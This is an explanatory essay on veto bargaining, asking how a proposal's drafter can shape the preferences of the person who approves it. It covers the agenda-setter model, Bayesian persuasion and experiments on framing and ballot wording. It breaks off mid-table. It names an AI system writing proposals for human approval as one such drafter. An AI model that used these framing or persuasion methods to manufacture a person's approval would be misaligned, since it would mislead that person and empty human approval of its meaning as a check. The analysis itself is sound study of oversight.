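# When the drafter of a proposal shapes the preferences of those who approve it

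## What approval by a veto holder shows, and when it becomes circular

In many decisions, one party, the drafter, writes a proposal, and another, the ratifier, accepts or rejects it but cannot change the text. The status quo is whatever stays in force if the ratifier rejects the proposal. Political scientists call this veto bargaining. For example, school boards submit budgets to local voters, governments submit treaties to legislatures, and legislatures send bills to a president. An AI system that writes a letter or a policy for a person to approve is also a drafter.

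Two ideas about vetoes depend on the ratifier having had a preference before the drafter started work, and on the drafter's work not having changed it. The first is that a veto seems to protect the ratifier well, especially when the drafter wants what the ratifier wants. The second is that the ratifier's approval looks like evidence that the two do want the same thing.

### The agenda-setter model

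Romer and Rosenthal (1978) built the standard model of this situation in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They were thinking of American local referendums, where a school superintendent or a committee proposes a level of spending and residents vote yes or no. Economists usually assumed that political competition would push spending to the level wanted by the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are ranked by how much spending they want. Romer and Rosenthal pointed out that this competition is absent when only one body can put proposals on the ballot. Voters cannot hold out for the budget they like best, because nobody will offer it. They can choose only between the proposed amount and a fallback set by law.

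The proposer in the original paper wants the largest budget it can get and knows exactly what the voters want. Romer and Rosenthal also try a proposer who wants a particular high figure, and the results barely change. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004), a review of the work that followed, reduces the model to two players and a line, which is enough for a worked example.

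Points on the line represent levels of spending. The status quo is 0, the ratifier's ideal is 0.3 and the drafter's ideal is 1. Each side judges an outcome only by how far it is from that side's ideal, and the ratifier's utility from an outcome *x* is −|*x* − 0.3|.

Rejection leaves spending at 0, which is 0.3 below the ratifier's ideal, so the ratifier will accept anything within 0.3 of that ideal, from 0 to 0.6. (For a status quo *q* and a ratifier's ideal *p* above it, the range runs from *q* to 2*p* − *q*.) The drafter wants 1, so it proposes 0.6, the closest point in that range. The ratifier is indifferent between 0.6 and 0, and is assumed to accept when indifferent.

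The ratifier ends up no better off than if it had refused, because 0.6 is as far from its ideal as 0 is. The drafter has taken the whole gain from the deal. If the ratifier had drafted the proposal, it would have chosen 0.3. The distance between 0.3 and 0.6 is the agenda-setter advantage.

The outcome depends heavily on the status quo. If it rises to 0.2, the ratifier accepts nothing above 0.4. If it falls to −0.4, the ratifier will accept 1, so the drafter gets everything it wants. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that proposes to replace an old bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority will approve a new one so expensive that every voter would have preferred to spend less on it.

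### Matched preferences and the veto test

If the drafter's ideal changes to 0.3, the same as the ratifier's, and everything else stays the same, the drafter proposes 0.3 and the ratifier accepts. The agenda-setter advantage disappears, although the drafter still has its monopoly over what goes to the vote.

| Drafter's ideal | Proposal | Ratifier's answer | Ratifier's gain over the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
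| 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | Yes | 0 |

This is why matched preferences look like a safeguard. If a ratifier can find a drafter who wants the same things, it can leave the writing to that drafter and lose nothing. But nobody can observe a drafter's ideal directly. The ratifier sees a draft and knows whether it likes it. It therefore reasons that because it was free to refuse and still approved, the drafter serves it. We call this inference the veto test.

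Approval alone is a poor test even when no one has influenced anyone else, because all three drafters in the table get it. Cameron and McCarty point out that when the players know one another's preferences, the drafter never sends a proposal that will fail, so an observer can infer nothing from the absence of vetoes about how much power the veto carries. For the same reason, an unbroken record of approvals is just as likely under a drafter who wants 1 as under one who wants 0.3. Cameron and McCarty also report a proof that, with preferences known, the drafter makes the same offer even when the ratifier can refuse it and wait for another, so being able to wait doesn't help the ratifier.

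A more careful ratifier would not only decide whether to approve the draft but also compare it with the ratifier's own ideal. With an ideal of 0.3, the ratifier would find a clear gap if the draft were at 0.6 and none if it were at 0.3. This stronger version of the veto test works inside the model because drafting the proposal doesn't change the ratifier's ideal.

### How the test becomes circular

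Suppose instead that the drafter moves the ratifier's ideal from 0.3 to 0.5. The ratifier will now accept anything up to 1, so the drafter proposes 1 and the ratifier approves it.

The outcome is 0.7 away from the ratifier's baseline ideal, the one it held before the drafter influenced it, while a refusal would have kept the outcome only 0.3 away. In the original example, the veto guaranteed the ratifier an outcome no worse than the status quo. Here the ratifier approves a proposal that it should have rejected under its baseline preference. If the drafter moves the ideal all the way to 1, the stronger version of the test also fails, because the ratifier finds no gap between the draft and its own wishes.

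Step by step, the problem is this:

1. The veto test compares the draft with the ratifier's preference at the time of approval.
2. The drafter helped to form that preference.
3. The two can therefore agree because the drafter aimed at what the ratifier wanted, or because the ratifier came to want what the drafter wrote.
4. The test comes out the same either way.
5. So a pass may show only that the influence worked.

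The "may" matters because step 2 is an empirical claim, and the effect it describes can be large or small. If the drafter moved the ratifier's ideal only from 0.30 to 0.31, the test is about as good as it was before. Researchers can measure how far real drafters move ratifiers, and much of the argument depends on those measurements. Theoretical work is needed too. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models a drafter who controls what the ratifier learns about its own best policy, and political theorists disagree about whether the baseline preference is the right one to check against.

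Not all influence is bad. A voter who wants school spending at 0.3 probably does not care about the number itself, but wants children to read well and taxes to stay low, and thinks 0.3 best balances the two. If the superintendent truthfully explains that a leaking roof will cost twice as much to fix next year, the voter's ideal may rise to 0.4. The voter still cares about the same things but has changed a belief about consequences. Coming to care less about taxes would be a different kind of change. Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Constructive Alignment*, which objects that research on aligning AI with human preferences mostly treats those preferences as fixed targets. They separate goals that people hold as means to an outcome from their momentary wants, their identities and their values. New facts most directly affect the goals held as means.

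The distinction between changing beliefs and changing wants does not separate acceptable influence from manipulation. The superintendent could lie about the roof, which would change only a belief. Hausman (2012) argues in *Constructing Preferences* that preferences are more than matters of taste and are open to rational scrutiny, as judgments are. If that is right, a drafter can sometimes give someone a good reason to want something new.

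Drafter-dependent approval is approval that the ratifier would have withheld if someone else had drafted or presented the proposal. It implies no wrongdoing, and the superintendent who explains the roof honestly and well may win it. Manufactured agreement is drafter-dependent approval that the drafter won by means, such as the lie about the roof, that gave the ratifier no better reasons to approve. An experimenter can look for drafter dependence by swapping drafters and counting the approvals, but the counts can't show whether the approval was manufactured, because that requires judging whether the drafter gave the ratifier better reasons.

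### Three routes of influence

A drafter can reach the ratifier's preference by framing, by option construction or by persuasion.

Framing means describing the same options differently. For example, the drafter can say that a budget keeps 95 percent of teachers or that it dismisses 5 percent. Option construction means deciding which alternatives the ratifier sees, how to define each one and what to leave out. The drafter in the Romer–Rosenthal model does some of this by keeping 0.3 off the ballot, but the voters' preferences stay fixed. Approval becomes circular when the menu changes how voters rank the options, as it might if seeing 0.6 next to 0.9 makes them think of 0.6 as the moderate choice. Persuasion covers the arguments, evidence and claims, true or false, that the drafter offers for the proposal.

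Persuasion is the most likely to give the ratifier reasons, though whether it does depends on what the drafter says. Framing is the least likely. In the clearest cases, two descriptions of the same proposal carry the same information, so any difference in approval cannot come from something the ratifier learned.

### Preferences that people form while answering

One reason a change of wording can change people's answers is that they often don't know what they want in the detail that the question demands. Slovic, one of the psychologists who did the early experiments, argues in his review *The Construction of Preference* that people form many preferences while they are answering, out of whatever the question makes prominent. A drafter who writes the question therefore helps shape these constructed preferences.

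The most famous evidence comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 percent chose the first program. Another 155 people read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under the first program, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Although the outcomes were identical to those in the first version, only 22 percent chose the first program.

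Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch by the starting point each wording suggests. "Saved" suggests starting from 600 deaths, so people see survivors as gains, and with gains they tend to take the sure thing. "Die" suggests starting from no deaths, so people see deaths as losses, and they will often gamble to avoid a sure loss.

If the two groups were alike, the drop from 72 to 22 percent means that at least half of these people would have answered differently under the other wording. An official who drafts the proposal can therefore get a large majority of the same population to support either the certain program or the gamble, whichever the official favors, without saying anything false.

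The effect has held up in replications, though at a smaller size. Gaines (2025) reviews them in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*. A joint project in which 36 research teams repeated the experiment found an effect 53 to 67 percent as large as the original. Gaines put a COVID-19 policy choice to 1,000 Americans in the fall of 2020 and found a gap of only about 5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most other replications from that year found effects at least as large as the joint project's, and nobody has a good explanation for why his result differed.

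Another objection is that the two groups were perhaps not reading the same options, because "200 people will be saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, found that the usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on which outcomes the descriptions mention. But a framing effect remained when DeKay (2026), in the follow-up *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions Are Matched and Complete*, gave 477 of 1,697 participants options that spelled out every outcome. So a rule that drafters must state both the lives saved and the lives lost would reduce their influence but not eliminate it.

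The other classic finding concerns the form of the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of bets worth almost the same on average. In one pair, the first bet had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, while the second had a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

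Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask a higher price for it. But 127 of the 173 students, or 73 percent, asked a higher price for the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one. They rated their preferences as just as strong when they reversed them as when they did not, so indifference does not explain the reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price, unlike people choosing between two bets, start from the amount they could win and usually adjust downward by too little, so the $16 largely determines their price.

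The reversals persisted when experienced gamblers bet real money. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) ran the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where a professional dealer ran the game and 44 players staked their own money. With the favorable bets, players chose the safer one 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81 percent) they then put a higher price on the riskier one. According to Slovic, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They controlled for 13 possible flaws, including the possibility that people behave oddly around psychologists, and still found the reversals.

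These players sincerely approve the safe bet when asked which one they want, but they also sincerely rank the risky bet higher when asked what each is worth. This is awkward for the veto test because a drafter who decides how to put the question can get either answer, and there may be no truer answer to compare them with.

### How far the problem goes

People can still have preferences before anyone asks about them, as one experiment in Tversky and Kahneman's own paper shows. They gave 150 people two choices about money side by side, and 73 percent picked a combination that was plainly worse than another available one. When they merged the two choices into one, so that a different group of 86 people could see the totals, all 86 took the better combination. People preferred more money to less in both cases, but presenting the choices separately hid which combination that preference favored.

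Slovic reports that reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent when the prizes were things like movie passes and dinners. They fell because a price in dollars no longer matched the way the prize was described. Economists eventually eliminated reversals in experimental markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Few ratifiers work under those conditions, and a voter may face a given ballot question only once.

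Kanwal and Tran summarize research on how choosing changes what people want, and report that this happens most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. If the same holds for a drafter's influence, the veto test should be fairly reliable when the ratifier has firm views on a familiar question, and least reliable when the ratifier has just received a forty-page proposal on a subject they had never thought about.

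## A model in which the proposer also controls what the ratifier learns

In the agenda-setter model, the drafter only chooses a proposal, but real drafters also argue for what they propose. A superintendent who puts a school budget on the ballot, for example, can also decide which studies of the schools to commission. Kim and colleagues add this power to the model. They find that a drafter whose proposals would otherwise always fail can win approval two-thirds of the time using only true evidence, and that a fully rational ratifier gains nothing, on average, by approving.

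### Who knows what

The status quo is again 0 and the drafter's ideal is 1. The ratifier's ideal, written θ, lies somewhere in a known range, but neither side knows where. Voters might be in this position if the spending they want depends on whether smaller classes improve reading, and nobody has tested this. A negative θ means they would want a cut if they knew the facts. The drafter never proposes a cut, because it prefers to leave spending at 0, which is the result of a rejection.

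The ratifier's loss is the square of the distance between θ and the outcome, so an outcome twice as far away is four times as bad. The drafter also dislikes large misses disproportionately, which makes it risk-averse.

Before the vote, the drafter can commission any study of θ, from one that reveals θ exactly to one that reveals nothing about it. The drafter must choose the design without knowing the result and cannot hide or alter the result. The ratifier knows the design, sees the result and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far new evidence should move a probability.

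Economists call this kind of influence Bayesian persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) introduced it in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so with no evidence she acquits everyone. If an investigation perfectly identified the guilty, she would convict 30. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that incriminates all the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent. She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but convicting is still reasonable because an incriminated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

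The prosecutor can influence the judge's beliefs, but across all the results an investigation might give, her estimate of the chance of guilt must average out to the 30 percent she started with. In this case she is 50 percent sure of guilt six times in ten and certain of innocence the other four. The prosecutor gains because, once she has enough doubt to acquit, further doubt does him no harm.

### The acceptance rule

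The ratifier compares its expected loss from a proposal *p* with its expected loss from the status quo. It accepts if

E[(*p* − θ)²] ≤ E[θ²],

where E means the average over everything the ratifier still considers possible. Expanding the left side gives *p*² − 2*p*E[θ] + E[θ²]. The E[θ²] terms cancel, and dividing by *p*, which is positive, leaves

*p* ≤ 2E[θ].

The ratifier therefore accepts a proposal only if it is at most twice the ratifier's expected ideal. If the ratifier knew θ, this would be the familiar rule that the proposal must be at least as close to its ideal as the status quo. When the ratifier is uncertain about θ, its decision depends only on its expected ideal, so the drafter can concentrate on raising that expectation.

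### Two approvals in three, with nothing gained

Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. Its average is 0, so without evidence the ratifier vetoes every positive proposal.

Now suppose the drafter commissions a study that reveals only whether θ is above −1/3. It is above that point two times in three, and the ratifier then knows its ideal lies between −1/3 and 1, with an average of 1/3. The drafter proposes 2/3 and the ratifier accepts. The other third of the time, θ is below −1/3 and spending stays at 0.

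The ratifier's gain from accepting 2/3 instead of keeping 0 is θ² − (2/3 − θ)², which simplifies to (4/3)θ − 4/9. Since θ averages 1/3, the expected gain is zero. The study is always accurate, but its threshold is low enough that in half of the approvals the ratifier's true ideal is below 1/3, and a veto would have left it better off. In a quarter of the approvals its true ideal is negative, so it has voted for an increase when it would have wanted a cut.

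Kim and colleagues prove that if the drafter's losses are also squared distances, no other study would serve the drafter better here. A bar at 0 would let the drafter propose 1, but the ratifier would approve only half the time, and the drafter prefers a smaller increase with fewer vetoes. They also work out what the drafter would get if the ratifier learned its own ideal exactly. The ratifier's gains in the last column follow from the same assumptions.

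| What the ratifier learns | Proposal | Approval | Drafter's expected loss | Ratifier's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None can pass | Never | 1.00 | 0 |
| Whether θ is above −1/3 | 2/3 | 2 in 3 | 0.41 | 0 |
| θ exactly, but the drafter does not | 2/3 | 1 in 3 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| θ exactly, and so does the drafter | 2θ, up to a limit of 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.58 | 0.13 |

The second and third rows have the same proposal, but the drafter's choice of study doubles the approval rate. Half of the approvals in the second row are therefore drafter-dependent, meaning that a neutral presenter who revealed everything would not have won them. They are not manufactured agreement, though, because the study gave the ratifier a real reason to approve. The ratifier's ideal is higher, on average, when the study's result is positive.

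Knowing its own ideal helps the ratifier less when the drafter knows it too. In the last row, the ratifier gains only when its ideal is above 1/2, where the drafter does not want more than 1. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyzes a drafter that always wants more and a ratifier that knows its own ideal. If the ratifier fully reveals that ideal, it gains nothing, as in the basic agenda-setter model.

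A yes-or-no study is easy to arrange because an endorsement can serve as one. In a summary for the *American Journal of Political Science*, Kim and colleagues describe an industry lobbyist who wants less regulation and faces a legislator unsure how much environmental damage would follow. If the legislator is fairly sympathetic, the lobbyist should seek the endorsement of a free-market think tank that supports deregulation except when the damage would be catastrophic. If the legislator is more skeptical, the lobbyist should turn to a more centrist think tank, whose endorsement is more convincing but harder to get.

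### When the drafter should reveal nothing

If the ratifier already expects its ideal to be 1/2 or more, it will accept 1, and the drafter has nothing to gain from a study.

Silence is also best for the drafter if θ cannot be negative. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 0.4. Without evidence, the ratifier accepts 0.4. If a study revealed which half of the range θ was in, the drafter would get 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average is still 0.4, so a risk-averse drafter prefers a certain 0.4.

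Negative ideals change this because a bad result then does the drafter only limited harm. In the example with the range from −1 to 1, a bad result lowers the ratifier's expected ideal to −2/3, but spending stays at 0 because only the drafter can put a cut to the vote. A good result raises spending to 2/3. Because the drafter controls the agenda, it can risk a bad result for the chance of a good one.

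With squared losses on both sides and θ equally likely to be anywhere in its range, silence is best exactly when −*L*(1 − 2*m*) ≤ *m*², where *L* is the lowest possible ideal and *m* is the average, assumed to be below 1/2. If the highest possible ideal is 1, this condition simplifies to *L* ≥ −1/3.

This is why Kim and colleagues conclude that persuasion helps the drafter most when the two sides start far apart. A drafter facing a sympathetic ratifier can get most of what it wants without providing information, but one facing a hostile ratifier gains little or nothing from controlling the agenda unless it can separate the favorable cases from the rest. Their formulas imply a limit, however. As *L* falls from −1/3 to −1, the reduction in the drafter's expected loss grows from 0 to 0.59, but it then shrinks to 0.40 at −2 and 0.20 at −5 because favorable cases become rare.

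Some of this depends on the ratifier's losses being squared. If its loss is instead the distance between the policy and its ideal, the average ideal no longer determines which proposals it accepts, and evidence can help the drafter even when the ratifier is certain to want an increase. Suppose the ratifier's ideal is either 0.1 or 0.7, with a 20 percent chance of 0.7, and the drafter's loss is also the distance from its own ideal. Without evidence, the ratifier accepts at most 0.27. With the study that is best for the drafter, the drafter gets 0.7 about half the time and 0.2 otherwise, for an average of 0.44.

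### Moving the ideal itself

So far the drafter has changed only the ratifier's estimate of its own ideal. Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender likewise cannot change what the receiver gains or loses from each outcome. But political preferences can change. Gerber and Jackson (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences and the Study of Institutions*, found that the relationship between Americans' party loyalties and their views on civil rights changed between 1956 and 1964, as the major parties changed their positions. The same happened with views on the Vietnam War between 1968 and 1972.

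This example is ours and not part of Kim and colleagues' model. The ratifier knows its ideal, which starts at 0.2. The drafter's ideal is 1, the status quo is 0 and losses are squared distances. Before making a proposal, the drafter can shift the ratifier's ideal, first to 0.5 and then to 1.

| Ratifier's ideal at the vote | Proposal | Gain over the status quo, by that ideal | Gain over the status quo, by the original ideal |
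|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (not moved) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.60 |

Measured from the original ideal, the ratifier's loss is 0.64 (0.8²) under policy 1 and 0.04 under the status quo, so approving policy 1 leaves the ratifier 0.60 worse off in both the second and third rows. Measured from the new ideal, the ratifier is indifferent between the two if the drafter has moved that ideal to 0.5, and strongly prefers policy 1 if the drafter has moved it to 1.

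Influence is greatest in the third row, but even the stronger version of the veto test detects no problem there because the two sides want exactly the same thing.

A drafter that only wants to pass this proposal would stop moving the ratifier at 0.5, where it already gets everything it wants. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) finds something similar in a model of an elite that pays to change public opinion. When the elite has no later votes to plan for, it moves support just far enough to win. But a ratifier at 0.5 would switch to a policy of 0.9 if anyone proposed it, so a drafter that wants its policy to survive later challenges has reason to move the ratifier further.

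If the ratifier moved because it learned something true, like the voter who hears about the leaking roof, the last column is the wrong one to use. But honest evidence cannot reliably move a ratifier toward the drafter's ideal. As with the judge's beliefs, a rational ratifier's expected ideal, averaged over all the results a study might give, must equal what it was before the study. In Kim and colleagues' example, it rises to 1/3 two times in three and falls to −2/3 one time in three, which averages to 0. If a drafter moves ratifiers toward its own ideal on issue after issue, then either it is picking issues on which the facts happen to favor it, or the ratifiers started with biased beliefs, or something other than rational learning is moving them, and a single vote is not enough to tell which.

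### If the ratifier is not perfectly rational

The ratifier's expected gain of zero in the worked example depends on its reading the study correctly. If it overreacts to a good result and raises its expected ideal to 1/2 instead of 1/3, it will accept a proposal of 1. This gives the drafter more than the rational model allows, and the ratifier's true expected gain is 2/3 − 1 = −1/3. If it underreacts and raises its estimate only to 1/6, it will accept at most 1/3, and its true expected gain is 1/9.

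*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) sums up a large body of research as showing that Bayes' rule is a useful standard but often a poor description of how people respond to information. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) models several such errors, including the kind of underreaction just described. Kamenica and Gentzkow themselves suggest that if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, limited rationality may be the reason.

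In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2021), Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested the theory in a laboratory. Senders chose in advance how their messages would depend on the facts, and the experimenters varied the chance that senders could secretly revise this plan after learning the facts. As the theory predicts, binding senders more tightly made them reveal more when they could lie, and less when they could only withhold. The theory also predicts that fully bound senders will reveal the same amount under both rules, but they revealed more when they could not lie. Some seem to have ignored that their plan was binding. Fréchette and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which senders could say anything, and receivers were often too trusting. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes evidence from outside the laboratory as "quite sparse."

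### If the drafter can shade the evidence

Kim and colleagues stress that the drafter must be bound to its study and to reporting the result truthfully. If it knew θ privately and could say anything, it would always claim that θ was high, and the ratifier would ignore it. Even a drafter that could withhold but not lie would usually fail to get the result in the worked example. If it found that θ was 0.9, it would publish the exact figure and propose 1. The ratifier would then read a vaguer report as a sign that θ was lower, and would accept less. Assuming that the drafter is bound in this way is reasonable for registered drug trials, whose designers must file their plans before gathering data, but much less so for a superintendent's speech.

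Without credible evidence, a rational ratifier can also reject too many proposals. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies a drafter that privately sees several workable policies and picks one to propose. In the paper's main example, there are eight policies, and the ratifier has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate the one proposed. The proposal would benefit both sides about 84 percent of the time. But a ratifier that cannot evaluate it approves only about 17 percent of the time, because the drafter may have picked it for selfish reasons. The overall approval rate, including cases where the ratifier can evaluate the proposal, is 34 percent. Both sides would do better if the drafter let a lottery pick the policy.

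### If there are more drafters or more voters

The ratifier's zero gain also depends on a single drafter controlling all the evidence. In the worked example, if the drafter fixed its study and proposal and an independent source then told the ratifier whether θ was above 1/3, the ratifier could veto the harmful half of the proposals it now approves. Its expected gain would rise from 0 to 0.15, the same as if it knew θ exactly.

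Having several voters can make matters worse. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, give an example with three voters and three equally likely situations. In each situation, the proposal gives a different voter a gain of 1.1 and the other two a loss of 1 each. Without evidence, every voter expects to lose 0.3 and votes no. The drafter commissions a study that always rules out one of the two false situations. The two voters who might still gain now each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so both vote yes and give the proposal a majority. The proposal passes every time, and every voter is worse off by 0.3 on average, although all three are rational and the study is always accurate. In the model, this cannot happen to a lone ratifier with a veto, because it would refuse any proposal it expected to make it worse off. A unanimity rule would give each of the three voters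 the same protection.

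## Ballot wording: how much it changes votes and who checks it

Voters rarely read the full text of a ballot measure. In a 2012 survey experiment, only 6 percent of respondents clicked on a link to the full text, which appeared right below the measure's short description. Most voters rely on the title and summary, plus whatever they have heard beforehand. Whoever writes the title and summary can change how a proposal looks without changing the proposal. Unlike the drafter in Kim and colleagues' model, this writer doesn't have to supply any evidence.

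In many American states, campaigners and a state official share the drafter's job. The campaigners write the proposed law and collect signatures for it, and the official then writes the description that voters see. The official may want the measure to fail, so the wording can lead voters to reject a proposal as well as approve it.

### How much wording changes answers in surveys

Researchers usually measure the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. The groups differ only by chance, so a large difference in their answers must come from the wording.

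In 2001, the British government was considering a referendum on replacing the pound with the euro. The British Election Study, an academic survey, asked 3,721 people by telephone how they would vote. *Framing Effects in Referendums on European Integration* (Hobolt, 2009) analyzes the results. Some groups chose between giving up the pound to join the euro and keeping the pound, while others chose between joining and rejecting the euro. The choice was the same, since joining the euro meant giving up the pound. Half of the groups also heard that the government recommended joining.

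| Answers on offer | Told of the government's recommendation | Yes (%) | No (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up the pound, or keep it | No | 24.4 | 61.8 | 13.6 |
| Join the euro, or reject it | No | 32.2 | 49.6 | 18.1 |
| Give up the pound, or keep it | Yes | 30.0 | 56.5 | 13.5 |
| Join the euro, or reject it | Yes | 32.7 | 53.0 | 12.5 |

Leaving out any mention of the pound raised support by about 8 points and cut opposition by 12, so the lead for "no" fell from 37 points to 17. "No" still won under every wording. A shift of that size would have decided the referendum if the country had been evenly divided.

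The government's recommendation raised support by nearly 6 points when the question mentioned the pound, but by almost nothing when it didn't. Hobolt found that the recommendation swayed only people who identified with the governing Labour Party. Mentioning the pound had less influence on people who followed politics closely.

American ballot measures show effects of a similar size. In *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, Barber, Gordon and colleagues tested whether the wording of measures that affect minority rights can exploit status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever is already in place. They randomly assigned survey respondents different ballot wordings for five policies and found that the wording changed the share voting for a measure by 5 to 8 percentage points. A measure that would get 46 percent under one wording could pass with 51 to 54 percent under another. The least informed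 people moved the most, which fits the British finding about attention to politics.

Ballot wording can be hard to read even when it isn't slanted. Shulman and colleagues tested responses to 40 items from real statewide ballots, all fairly neutral and little covered in the news. According to *Yes, No, or No Idea?*, a University of Florida summary of the research, people were more likely to support items written in common words, and tended to vote no or skip the question when they struggled with the text. The researchers think that people who know little about a measure go by how they feel, and mistake the ease of reading for a good feeling about the proposal. The measures that passed in the study closely matched those that had passed in real elections.

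That match makes the finding more believable, but it doesn't prove that the wording caused the difference. The 40 items were different proposals, and those written in plain words may also have been simpler or more attractive. An experiment that tested the same measure in both plain and legal language would separate the two explanations.

### Descriptions that add a warning

A drafter can also describe the consequences of a yes or no vote. Hobolt tested this in January 2008 with a survey of about 2,000 British adults, run by the polling company YouGov, on the Lisbon Treaty, which changed how the European Union works. One group read only that governments had signed the treaty and that some countries would hold a referendum. Another group also read that some experts had warned that Britain would surrender further powers to the EU if it accepted the treaty.

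The warning raised opposition from 40.6 to 59.3 percent, by far the largest effect in either of Hobolt's experiments. Support barely fell, from 17.4 to 15.8 percent. Nearly all of the change came from the undecided, whose share fell from 42 to 25 percent. People with no opinion on the treaty seem to have formed one from a single sentence, while those who already supported it seem mostly to have kept their view.

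A different group read that some experts had warned that rejecting the treaty would lead Britain to leave the EU. Support rose to 23.1 percent, but opposition also rose slightly, to 42.9 percent. Hobolt suggests that some people liked the idea of leaving.

This second warning changes how voters see the status quo rather than the proposal. In the agenda-setter model, a ratifier accepts a wider range of proposals when the status quo is worse, so a drafter can win approval for a worse proposal by making the status quo sound worse, without changing the ratifier's ideal outcome. As with the superintendent's leaking roof, whether this counts as manufactured agreement depends on whether the warning is true.

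Attentive people responded more than others to the warning about leaving the EU, whereas they had responded less to the mention of the pound. Hobolt had predicted this, reasoning that people who follow politics are better at using new information and less easily swayed by a change of wording alone. The evidence supports this only partly, because attention made no clear difference to the effect of the warning about surrendering powers.

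### Why a campaign can shrink the effect

Survey respondents usually read a question and answer it at once. Real voters have often had months to hear about the measure.

In the summer of 2010, political scientists surveyed 6,101 Americans to test how much ballot wording changes votes. They wrote competing descriptions of two measures, one about same-sex marriage and the other about public funding for abortion. Some respondents also saw which prominent interest groups had endorsed each side. The descriptions changed how people voted, even on these familiar and divisive subjects, but the endorsements greatly reduced the effect. A voter who learns that a trusted group opposes a measure has less need to work out its meaning from the ballot text.

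A clerical error in California that November made it possible to test the effect of ballot wording on real votes. Courts had ordered changes to the wording of two propositions, but Fresno County failed to make them, so only its voters saw the original wording. Binder, Childers and Johnson used this difference in *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* (2015).

The wording affected the vote on Proposition 22, which dealt with the division of tax revenue between state and local governments and received little attention. Both sides had campaigned hard on Proposition 23, which would have overturned California's global-warming law, and Binder and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of wording on that vote. They also used the same wordings to survey people in an area where neither measure was prominent, to help separate the influence of the text from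 that of the campaign.

The difference probably has several causes. Survey respondents rely mostly on the wording, whereas voters who have been through a long campaign know much more about the measure. Many voters have made up their minds before they see the ballot, so the text may only remind them which measure it is. Opponents can also supply whatever the drafter left out. For example, if a ballot mentions only joining the euro, they can tell voters that this means giving up the pound.

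Fresno is only one county, and any comparison has to account for how its voters differ from other Californians. The two propositions differed in subject as well as publicity, and there may be a small effect even though the result was not statistically significant. Hobolt also cites research showing that when two descriptions compete, the stronger one tends to win, so a campaign may not cancel out a drafter's influence. If the drafter has already found the most persuasive way to describe a measure, campaigners may repeat it.

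Even so, the Fresno result and the endorsement experiment support the same conclusion. Survey effects of 5 to 8 points are probably a fair guide to obscure measures and an overestimate for famous ones. For the veto test, a yes vote on an obscure question about tax revenue is therefore weaker evidence of what voters want than a yes vote on a measure they have argued about for months.

### Testing a question before the vote

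British law requires the Electoral Commission (2015), an independent body that Parliament set up, to report on whether voters can understand a proposed referendum question. Under the Commission's own guidelines, a question also should not encourage voters to consider one answer more favorably than another.

In its bill for the referendum on EU membership, the government proposed the question "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?" with the answers "Yes" and "No." The Commission hired the research company GfK to test the question on members of the public through 5 focus groups, 24 in-depth interviews and 65 shorter ones. It also consulted campaigners, academics and plain-language experts.

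People found the question easy to understand, but some thought it was biased because it mentioned only remaining and because "yes" stood for the status quo. The Commission judged the question "not significantly leading," but worried that people who wanted to leave would not accept the result, especially if remain won. It recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing "Yes" and "No" with full answers to remain or to leave. Prime Minister David Cameron, who later campaigned to remain, accepted the change.

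The Commission had found that people perceived bias in the wording, but it had not measured whether the wording changed votes. Interviews and focus groups are good at revealing what people notice about a question, but wording can influence people without their noticing, and people who complain about it may vote as they would have anyway. Measuring the effect would have required a larger survey that randomly assigned each person one of the two questions.

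Two polling companies had already tested the original question and alternatives much like the one the Commission chose. Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* compares the results.

| Polling company | Lead for staying in, "Yes"/"No" question | Lead for staying in, alternative question |
|---|---|---|
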